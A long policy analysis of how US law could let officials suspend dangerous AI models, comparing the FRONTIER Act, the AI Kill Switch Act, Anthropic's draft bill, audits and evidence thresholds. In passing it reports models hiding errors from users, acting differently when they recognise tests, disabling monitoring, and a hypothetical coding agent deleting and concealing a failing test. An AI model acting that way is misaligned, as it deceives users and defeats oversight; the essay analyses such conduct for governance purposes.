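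That exclusivity clause is partly a response to what happened in June. It would stop a future secretary from using export controls against a model when the real concern was that the model was dangerous, and the developer could sue if one tried. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and if a future secretary gave the same reason, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive. The clause also means that if the Commerce Secretary read the water-plant report and did nothing, no other federal official could step in on the ground of catastrophic risk.

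### A judge

Anthropic's draft bill would have the government ask a court before suspending a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The Commerce Department would determine that a model posed a sufficiently grave and imminent risk, then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend it. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

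Unlike the injunctions in the two House bills, this one seems to require no breach of the statute, only the danger itself.

The main difference from the FRONTIER Act's emergency power is whether the model stays online during the dispute. An order under that Act takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the model stays offline unless the developer gets the order lifted. Under the court-first design, the model stays online until a judge acts. The judge must also be persuaded that the model is dangerous, whereas a judge reviewing a secretary's order asks only whether the decision was reasonable. If two good engineers disagreed about whether the attack code would work on a real plant, the Secretary could side with either of them and a court would probably uphold the decision. Under the court-first design, a judge who couldn't tell which engineer was right would probably refuse to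 issue the order.

Reuters reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft plainly gives the government less power than the Act does. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one worries more about the government wrongly restricting a model or failing to restrict a dangerous one. Federal judges hold office for life, and neither the President nor a developer can dismiss them. If a judge had been deciding in June, the judge would have made Lutnick explain what his letter left out and could have heard Anthropic's evidence first. The judge might then have refused the order or limited it to the technique that Amazon had reported.

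Delay is a less serious objection than it sounds, because in an emergency a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. Going to court first might delay the government by a day if Anthropic's draft allows these orders, but the water-plant attacks could be circulating for weeks if it requires a full hearing. Judges' lack of expertise is a bigger problem. Few could assess a jailbreak without help, so they would depend on experts the two sides hired, although a court can also appoint its own.

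A judge also can't start a case. If the Commerce Department preferred not to act, the court-first design would do nothing about it.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, because the law would regulate it and it was the target of the June order. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the broadcaster CNA, and an overnight shutdown would presumably be worse for a listed company. The firm made a similar proposal in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October. In that letter it also opposed requiring developers to build switches that can shut down a whole model, and preferred narrower steps such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

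None of this makes the proposal wrong. The June order is good evidence that a secretary can shut down a model without giving adequate reasons, no matter who points it out. But a developer drafting a proposal would probably focus more on wrongful shutdowns than on slow ones, so legislators should look most closely at what the government could do in the hours before a judge rules. One possible compromise is to let the Secretary suspend a model for several days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The Senate negotiators seem closer to the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft Stan described, the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power to give the government.

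### A board or a specialist office

Several people could share the decision. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim to create an AI Safety Board. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls the bill the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*. A single objection defeats such a request, so its failure is weak evidence of how the bill would do in an ordinary vote.

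An earlier Warner bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is a useful example of how to build such a board. It would create an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI. The heads of NIST, CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members would decide by majority vote, elect a chair, disclose financial ties, and abstain from votes that would directly benefit them or their employers.

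A board like this brings together people who understand power grids, hacking and AI, and it is harder to bully than one official. But it is less independent than it looks, because a determined Commerce Secretary could probably appoint a majority. The bill sets no upper limit on how many members each official may choose, and the Secretary picks a share of the government members and all the outsiders. The conflict-of-interest rules would also keep most industry members out of the most important votes, because there are so few leading developers and an employee of one would gain if the board took a rival's model offline.

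Under Warner's July bill, the board would design tests and recommend good practice, but it could not suspend anything. The bill's enforceable requirement is that developers give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. A developer that missed this deadline would face fines of at least $100,000 a day, unless it withdrew the model and handed it over within seven days of a warning. A developer that gave access on time could then release the model whatever the NSA thought of it.

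A board with the power to suspend a model would have to meet, hear from the developer and vote. The bill also requires public notice of meetings, although the board could close them to discuss classified or sensitive matters. This process seems too slow for the first night of an emergency, but it would be tolerable for deciding whether to extend a suspension for another three months.

Giving the decision to one specialist would be faster. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The President would have appointed its head, an under secretary with national security experience, subject to Senate confirmation. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill with four colleagues from both parties on 19 December 2024, and it died when that Congress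 ended two weeks later.

This under secretary would have had the power that the FRONTIER Act gives to the Secretary. A developer would have had to test a model and submit the results before releasing it. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review them, and the under secretary could have prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The Secretary would have become involved only if the developer appealed.

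S. 5616, the 2024 bill, therefore reverses the arrangement in the 2026 FRONTIER Act, under which an expert advises and a politician decides. It lets the expert, an under secretary, decide and has the Secretary hear appeals. Because only a developer could appeal, the Secretary could have overturned a ban but could not formally have banned a model that the under secretary had passed. The Secretary could still have put informal pressure on the under secretary, who would have been a subordinate.

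The bill's power to prohibit a model came at the end of a review that began when the developer announced plans to release it. The bill's weakness was that it gave the office no clear power to act on an audit that arrived after release, as the water-plant audit did.

The Atlantic Council has proposed a compromise in which BIS could act only on a written finding from CAISI. CAISI's specialists would judge whether the model was dangerous, and BIS, as the political office, would decide how to respond. In June, CAISI would have had to state in writing what the Amazon report showed before Lutnick could send his letter. If Anthropic is right that CAISI's researchers later judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, CAISI might never have issued the finding.

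The proposal protects against unjustified orders but not against inaction, since BIS could ignore an alarming finding. Both offices also belong to the same department, so a Secretary who wanted a finding could pressure CAISI's director to produce one. Congress could try to protect the director from dismissal, but in recent years the Supreme Court has struck down such protection for the heads of other agencies. A duty to publish the finding, with secret details removed, would be easier to defend in court and might work nearly as well.

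### State attorneys general

State attorneys general don't work for the President, and most are elected, so they are a possible backup when federal officials fail to act. California, New York and Illinois have passed the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, according to Senator Wiener's office (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

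California's law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach, with higher fines for repeat violations. In the water-plant case, California's attorney general could seek a fine if the company had ignored its own safety plan, but SB 53 gives no one the power to take the model offline based on an auditor's safety finding. After new details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the legislators behind the three state laws called for the companies to agree to slow development.

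California nearly adopted a stronger power in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Like Anthropic's design, it would have required the state to go to court first, and the judge could have enforced the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models.

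The FRONTIER Act would take away much of the power states now have. Its July text would bar them from placing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. In exchange, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the IVOs' reports and could sue a developer that neglected its assessment duties. A federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. A state attorney general might therefore learn that the water-plant model was dangerous at about the same time as the Commerce Department, but be able to do little except sue to make the company carry out its assessment duties.

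Emergency suspension is not one of the three areas, though, and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. A state could argue that its attorney general could still seek a court order against an imminently dangerous model. The developer would reply that Congress meant the Commerce Secretary to decide for the whole country. The state would have a stronger case under a law that applies to every business, such as public nuisance law, because the bill expressly preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. A state licensing scheme that required outside approval before release would probably be preempted.

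There is a practical case for keeping suspensions national. If a California court ordered the water-plant model offline, the company might block only users in California, and an attacker in Ohio could still use it. If the company withdrew the model everywhere, one state would have decided for the other 49. The White House objects more broadly to what it calls a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" (quoted in Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, 2026). A December 2025 executive order discourages state regulation by threatening to withhold federal money.

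On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other groups in asking Senate leaders to make any federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's November outline moves toward this approach. Reuters reported that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. The company wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if its bill is strong enough to replace the state laws it would override.

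A federal statute that sets aside state safety laws should replace them with something at least as effective. On suspension that wouldn't take much, because existing state laws offer so little, but this could change before Congress acts. Newsom convened a panel in September to propose new safety requirements, and its work prompted Anthropic's letter about court orders. Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

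### Staff and money

Whoever signs the order will depend on people who can test a model, and the government has few of them in stable jobs. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took part in the June talks about restoring Anthropic's models but left in July after three months. The director of NIST took over temporarily while looking for a successor, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The work is also getting harder. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is becoming harder to understand why they do what they do.

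The FRONTIER Act would create a new office rather than build on CAISI. The new Under Secretary would have to find staff and, within 180 days of the Act's passage, write rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing IVOs. An emergency could occur during this work. The sponsors' June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill dropped both provisions and authorises no money for the new office.

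S. 5616 had a more realistic plan for funding and staffing. It would have authorised $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. The bill required the staff to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and eight agencies, including the NSA and the Department of Energy, would each have lent at least one employee for a year or more. Fifty specialists would not match a leading developer's safety staff, but they could probably reproduce an auditor's jailbreak in a few days.

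The Kill Switch Act gives CISA no money for the duties it assigns. The agency's director would have to revise the rules every year, investigate incidents, check that companies had obeyed shutdown orders, and answer requests for reconsideration within five days. The Treasury is new to this work. It helps lead the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* found little public information about which of its offices would do the work or how much they could handle. The Department of Energy, which would run the testing under Senator Hawley's bill, has national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets, but it would have only 90 days to set up the programme, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

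Even if the government had to go to court first, the Commerce Department would still have to prepare the evidence, because a judge has no testing staff. A state attorney general would probably have to get it from an auditor.

Staffing matters most for designs that give specialists a veto. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, a vacancy or backlog at CAISI could stop BIS from acting on a model that everyone agreed was dangerous. Congress could reduce that risk by naming a deputy who can sign findings and by letting BIS restrict a model for a few days while CAISI finishes its tests. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would help by establishing a similar centre in law, so that a future Secretary couldn't close it alone. Dropping the requirement for a finding would avoid the delay, but a Secretary without capable testers would have to rely on whoever had sent in the report,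 which in June was Amazon, a developer of competing models.

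## Turning an audit into evidence an official can act on

The official who signs a restriction order will usually rely on tests that someone else ran. In the water-plant case, the auditor's report has to reach an official who did not see the tests and who has to turn it into a written finding that a court will accept. The auditor may have checked the wrong thing or have no duty to tell the government, and the company paying for the audit may prefer a favorable report.

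### Compliance and adequacy

Under the FRONTIER Act, outsiders would review developers in two ways. In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published safety plan. In an adequacy assessment, an IVO judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a compliance audit every year. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an adequacy assessment, and *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that there are roughly five of them. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned any revenue and still escape the assessment.

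A compliance audit can't support an emergency order by itself. Suppose the water-plant company's plan promised tests for biological weapons and for attacks on office networks but didn't mention industrial control software. If the company ran every test it promised, it would pass the audit with a model that can attack water plants. If it skipped some, it could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, but a skipped test doesn't show the model is dangerous.

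An adequacy assessment comes closer. The IVO would ask whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the sponsors' June draft, compares this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which managers design a company's financial controls and auditors attest to them. It warns that such reviews drift towards box-ticking unless the standard sets a minimum requirement, and the IVO's standard is a cost-benefit judgment.

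The Secretary's test is different, because an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the model's benefits. A safety plan can be inadequate for years without any emergency. An IVO, however, must alert the Secretary only if a model fails the cost-benefit test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that saw such a risk but thought the model's benefits justified it would arguably have no duty to report it. Congress could fix this by requiring IVOs to report any imminent catastrophic risk and leaving the Secretary to weigh the benefits.

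### From the IVO to the Secretary

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and that its proposed tests and methods are adequate. The developer would then choose an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrective actions it recommends. A Massachusetts proposal would require evaluations every four months, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports it while OpenAI and Google oppose it.

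The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO would have another seven days to say whether that is enough, and the Under Secretary would receive the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could.

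A jailbreak discovered in May would need to be assessed before the next regular report. If new information showed that an earlier favourable report no longer held, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. That report must address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The Under Secretary could also demand an ad hoc assessment at any time. In the water-plant case, the government could use this power to have a second IVO try to reproduce the attacks before anyone took the model offline.

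The process is faster in an emergency. Once an IVO determines that a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, without waiting for the developer's reply. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets no deadline for that determination, so an IVO could spend three weeks confirming what it already suspected. Some delay is useful, because a referral based on findings nobody can reproduce would waste the first days of an emergency, but an IVO that wanted to keep its client could also use the need for confirmation as an excuse to stall. The Secretary would not have to act on a referral or even answer it. Requiring a written reply within a few days would make it much harder to ignore a referral quietly.

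The auditor in the example may not be an IVO, and would then have no duty to refer anything. The bill would let members of the public confidentially report "critical safety incidents", but these are events such as the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control or actual catastrophic harm, so a jailbreak that a researcher finds in testing doesn't qualify. The auditor could still write to the Secretary, who may act on evidence from anyone, as Lutnick did with Amazon's report. Most evidence would probably arrive this way in the law's early years, because the largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its licence, while the emergency power has no such delay.

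### The evaluators in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill also relies on private evaluators but gives the government less control over who they are. They would register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites criticism by Transformer's Shakeel Hashim. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

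In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) had warned of the same danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and it raised the possibility of licensing. A spokesperson said the draft bill is aligned with that framework, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, but the published accounts of the draft mention none of these safeguards. Anthropic's promised rewrite concerns the wording on state laws.

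The draft also has a 72-hour deadline, but Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* says the 72 hours start when the evaluator finishes its assessment. An evaluator that found the water-plant jailbreak in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

The June framework also includes an option for legislators that would give evaluators much more influence. An agency could seek remedies only for listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's conclusion that a model poses a significant catastrophic risk. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would stop an official from inventing a danger, but a lenient evaluator could also block an order by finding nothing wrong, so it would be more important that the developer not choose the evaluator.

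### The technical assessment

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding". The assessment applies those methods to the model. In the water-plant case, a published method might require two teams to reproduce the jailbreak and then run the attack code against a replica of a plant's control system.

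The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and the provision gives the Secretary an incentive not to. A Secretary who publishes careful methods has to follow them before every final order and gives developers a list of possible mistakes to look for. Publishing none avoids both the work of an assessment and the risk of losing in court for misapplying a method.

Publishing the test method would make orders that follow it easier to defend as reasoned, and developers could run the tests themselves and fix problems early. Those benefits might persuade a Secretary who expects to use the power and wants the orders to be upheld, but they would not persuade one who wants to keep as much discretion as possible.

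The Secretary can issue a provisional order without an assessment even if assessment methods exist. That exception makes sense because testers may need days or weeks and the order lasts at most 45 days. There is less reason to allow a final order without an assessment. Congress could set a deadline for publishing methods and require an assessment for every final order. If no published method fits, the assessment would have to include an explanation of the methods used. King suggests that CAISI could supply shared methods. To stop developers from training models to pass the tests, CAISI could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret. Developers would still learn more than they do from the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409.

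### How much a test can prove

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose each attempt at the water-plant jailbreak independently has a 1% chance of working. A tester who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). The tester would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while an attacker can easily make thousands.

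A jailbreak may work only some of the time, so two honest teams can disagree about whether it exists, and a company that fails to reproduce it in 50 attempts has not disproved it. A finding should give the number of attempts and successes and the exact version of the model and its safeguards, since the company may change either from one day to the next.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the safety group's earlier work with OpenAI showed how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. A good test result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe,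 and an official should be slow to lift an order because of one.

Alarming findings about what a model can do are stronger evidence than findings about what it is inclined to do. If a model's code opens the valves on a replica plant, the model can write such code, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that tries to disable its monitoring in a staged scenario may be responding to the artificial setting, and its developer will certainly argue that it was. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, so even developers' best tests of this kind need checking.

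An attacker with working code still has to get into the plant's network to poison a city, and the operators may notice and close the valves by hand. An AI auditor probably knows little about these obstacles, so the official would need evidence from CISA or the plants. The official should also compare the model with others. The UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to a December 2025 report described by MeriTalk, so a jailbreak alone doesn't distinguish one model from its competitors. The finding has to cover what help the jailbreak unlocks and how much harder that help would be to get elsewhere.

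Current tests seem good enough to support a short, narrow order when a second team has reproduced a dangerous capability. An official should also have evidence about the real targets and their likely attackers before ordering a 90-day suspension of a model that millions of people use.

### Who pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's results. It doesn't repeat those bans for IVOs. The Under Secretary would write their conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs remain independent.

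A ban on results-based pay doesn't remove the pressure to keep a client. With roughly five companies required to hire an IVO, an IVO that loses one client could lose a fifth of its potential market. King expects competition to improve the work, because developers will avoid IVOs with a reputation for being slow or incompetent and the Commerce Department can revoke the licences of bad ones. But developers might also avoid IVOs with a reputation for being strict. Paying IVOs from a common industry fund and assigning them at random, both ideas in Anthropic's framework, would address that risk more directly.

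The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the licensed IVO that had assessed it only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A water company could not recover the cost of ruined equipment from the IVO. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one missed jailbreak could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes much of their financial reason to be careful, leaving the loss of their licence as the main sanction.

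The immunity also seems to have a gap, because it covers only losses connected with a catastrophic risk that materialises. If an IVO raised a false alarm and the developer lost months of sales, the developer might be able to sue. The IVO could answer that the law required the referral, but it would be safer to protect good-faith referrals expressly. Otherwise an IVO would have better legal protection for missing a danger than for reporting one that turned out not to exist. The licensing rules create the opposite incentive, because an IVO whose approved models prove inadequate would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

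### Evaluators inside the companies

While Congress considers IVOs, developers have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. When the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it relied on written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents that the company chose to share (METR, 2025). Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

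METR can look for problems that Anthropic hasn't thought to mention, which could produce much better evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

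OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

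Apollo's terms with OpenAI could keep evidence from reaching an official. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. An official might therefore read that a model is dangerous without seeing the reasons, which a court would want to know. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary and the Attorney General demand an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials.

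*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke its access at any time. More money may help with staffing, and METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but funding doesn't prevent Anthropic from revoking access. Developers also still choose their reviewers, and early in October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people interviewed for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and its later terms with METR are more generous. But a company that grants access voluntarily can still withdraw it if the findings threaten its business.

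### Whether companies would share less

Anthropic lost its two best products in June after researchers at another company sent the government a report. A developer might conclude that it should run fewer tests, write less down and keep outsiders away. If so, a power to suspend models could leave officials knowing less about them.

The FRONTIER Act's first protection against this is mandatory access. A very large developer that refused an IVO access could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the IVO would have to describe any significant limits on its access. This works for existing documents but less well for tests that a company decides not to run, so the government also needs ad hoc assessments and its own testers. It needs employees who will speak up, too, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft. Anthropic's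 draft includes some, according to Business Today.

The bill exempts IVO reports in the government's hands from public-records requests and allows redactions in the published versions. These protections should reassure companies about trade secrets, but they won't ease a company's fear of losing its product.

Aviation offers a more promising approach. Crews who promptly report their own near misses almost always escape discipline, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, and regulators learn about problems before they cause crashes. Congress could similarly waive fines for developers that promptly report their own violations. The Secretary would still need the power to suspend their models, because a prompt report doesn't make a dangerous model safe.

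The chance to fix a problem first is probably the bill's best incentive for developers to report one. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A company that reported the water-plant jailbreak together with a working fix might avoid an order altogether. If it kept quiet and the auditor went to the Secretary a month later, with attacks already spreading, the Secretary could issue the order without giving the company that chance.

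A developer that keeps quiet also takes a risk, because victims, rivals and employees can all reveal what it has hidden. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach five days before OpenAI published its own account. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

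The objection is therefore much stronger against voluntary arrangements than against a statute that makes access compulsory. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's consent. If officials began using its findings to suspend models while access was still voluntary, Anthropic and its competitors would have a good reason to let fewer evaluators in.

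## Setting the threshold for action

An official with solid evidence still needs a legal test for how much danger justifies acting. In the water-plant case, a few words in that test could determine whether the official may take the model offline in May, when the auditor reports the jailbreak, or only after somebody has used it to poison people.

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft all set such a test. The table gives their main terms, taken from the U.S. House texts of the two bills and from Reuters for Anthropic's draft.

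| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official must find | A foreseeable and material risk that is "present or impending" | An incident that "has occurred" | A foreseeable, imminent risk |
| Harm to people | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | At least 10 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | At least $100 million in economic damage | More than $1 billion in damage |
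| Causes that count | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model; evading control | Unintended conduct that does the harm above; or, with no minimum harm, resisting a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, or loss of control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or evading the developer's controls |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk comes from state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the sponsors' June discussion draft largely followed the state laws' definition, and The News calls Anthropic's clause similar to the one in California's SB 53. The state laws mostly use the definition to decide which dangers a developer must plan for and report. A broad definition is safe there because an unnecessary page in a safety plan does little harm. The FRONTIER Act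 uses nearly the same words to decide when an official may shut a model down.

### What the definitions leave out

If a hospital model miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients, the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't apply, because nobody used the model as a weapon, it didn't evade anyone's control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault. The Kill Switch Act would apply, since the developer did not intend the deaths. Anthropic's shorter list, as Reuters describes it, would not cover a model that helped somebody make nerve gas, because the only weapons on the list are biological.

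The FRONTIER Act also requires the harm to come from "a single incident". If the water-plant jailbreak spread online and 200 gangs each did $10 million of damage to a different plant, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. The Secretary would have to persuade a court that the shared jailbreak made them all one incident. A published jailbreak could easily cause scattered harm like this, so Congress should let the Secretary add up the damage from attacks that depend on the same flaw.

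Both House bills also limit which models and companies they cover. A FRONTIER Act order can apply to any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. But the Under Secretary may only raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a company could build an equally dangerous model below that threshold, and the Secretary would have no authority over it. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. Homeland Security would update those definitions annually and could broaden or narrow them.

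### What has to be imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Imminent" usually means about to happen, but read literally, this definition requires only the risk to be close, not the deaths, so the word rules out very little. If a jailbreak gives attackers a small chance of poisoning a city at some point in the next five years, that risk is present today.

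A developer would argue that Congress can't have meant this in a section about emergencies. The bill summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) refers to the point when the risk "has passed", which fits a short-lived danger better than a permanent one. The Secretary's reading would not settle the matter, because judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. A judge would probably want some evidence that people could be hurt soon.

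The ambiguity also affects when an order ends. The Secretary must rescind it once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, which may never happen if any lasting danger counts as "present". A clearer test would require a material risk that the harm will occur before the developer can fix the problem. If the water-plant company needs three weeks for its fix, the official would have to ask whether anyone could poison a city in that time, which CISA and the plant operators could at least try to answer.

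None of the three tests specifies a probability. "Foreseeable" rules out harms that nobody could have expected, and "material" presumably rules out trivial risks, but the Secretary otherwise has wide discretion. One secretary might treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of poisoning a large city as material, while another might require a chance of 1 in 5. The bill's standard for IVOs expressly takes account of the "probability and magnitude" of a model's risks, but the emergency test sets a minimum size for the harm and doesn't mention its probability.

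Congress could require the written finding to give a rough range for the chance of an attack and explain the estimate. A judge could then see whether the Secretary believed the chance was closer to 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000, and whether the evidence supported that estimate. Setting a fixed percentage as the threshold wouldn't help much, because nobody can measure the chance of a novel attack that precisely.

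The Kill Switch Act avoids most of this guesswork by letting the Secretary give orders only after a covered incident has occurred. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in a passage about the graduated responses that companies might have to be able to carry out. In May, with a working jailbreak but no victims, Homeland Security could not use this power on the water-plant model. The company would also have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so the official might not hear about the first attack until two weeks after the company did.

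Waiting for harm prevents officials from shutting down a company's product over a danger that has only been described on paper. But the Act sets a very low threshold for some behavior. A model can trigger the power by hiding an action from its monitors or pursuing a goal nobody intended, even if it does no damage. An AI coding agent that deletes a failing test and then conceals the deletion might do both. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Officials can't use the Act to stop a dangerous model that does exactly what a criminal asks until people have died or lost a great deal of money, yet the Act applies to a fairly harmless model that cheats on a task.

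### When other models can do the same thing

A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model will often argue that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Whether this defeats an order under the FRONTIER Act depends on two passages that are hard to reconcile.

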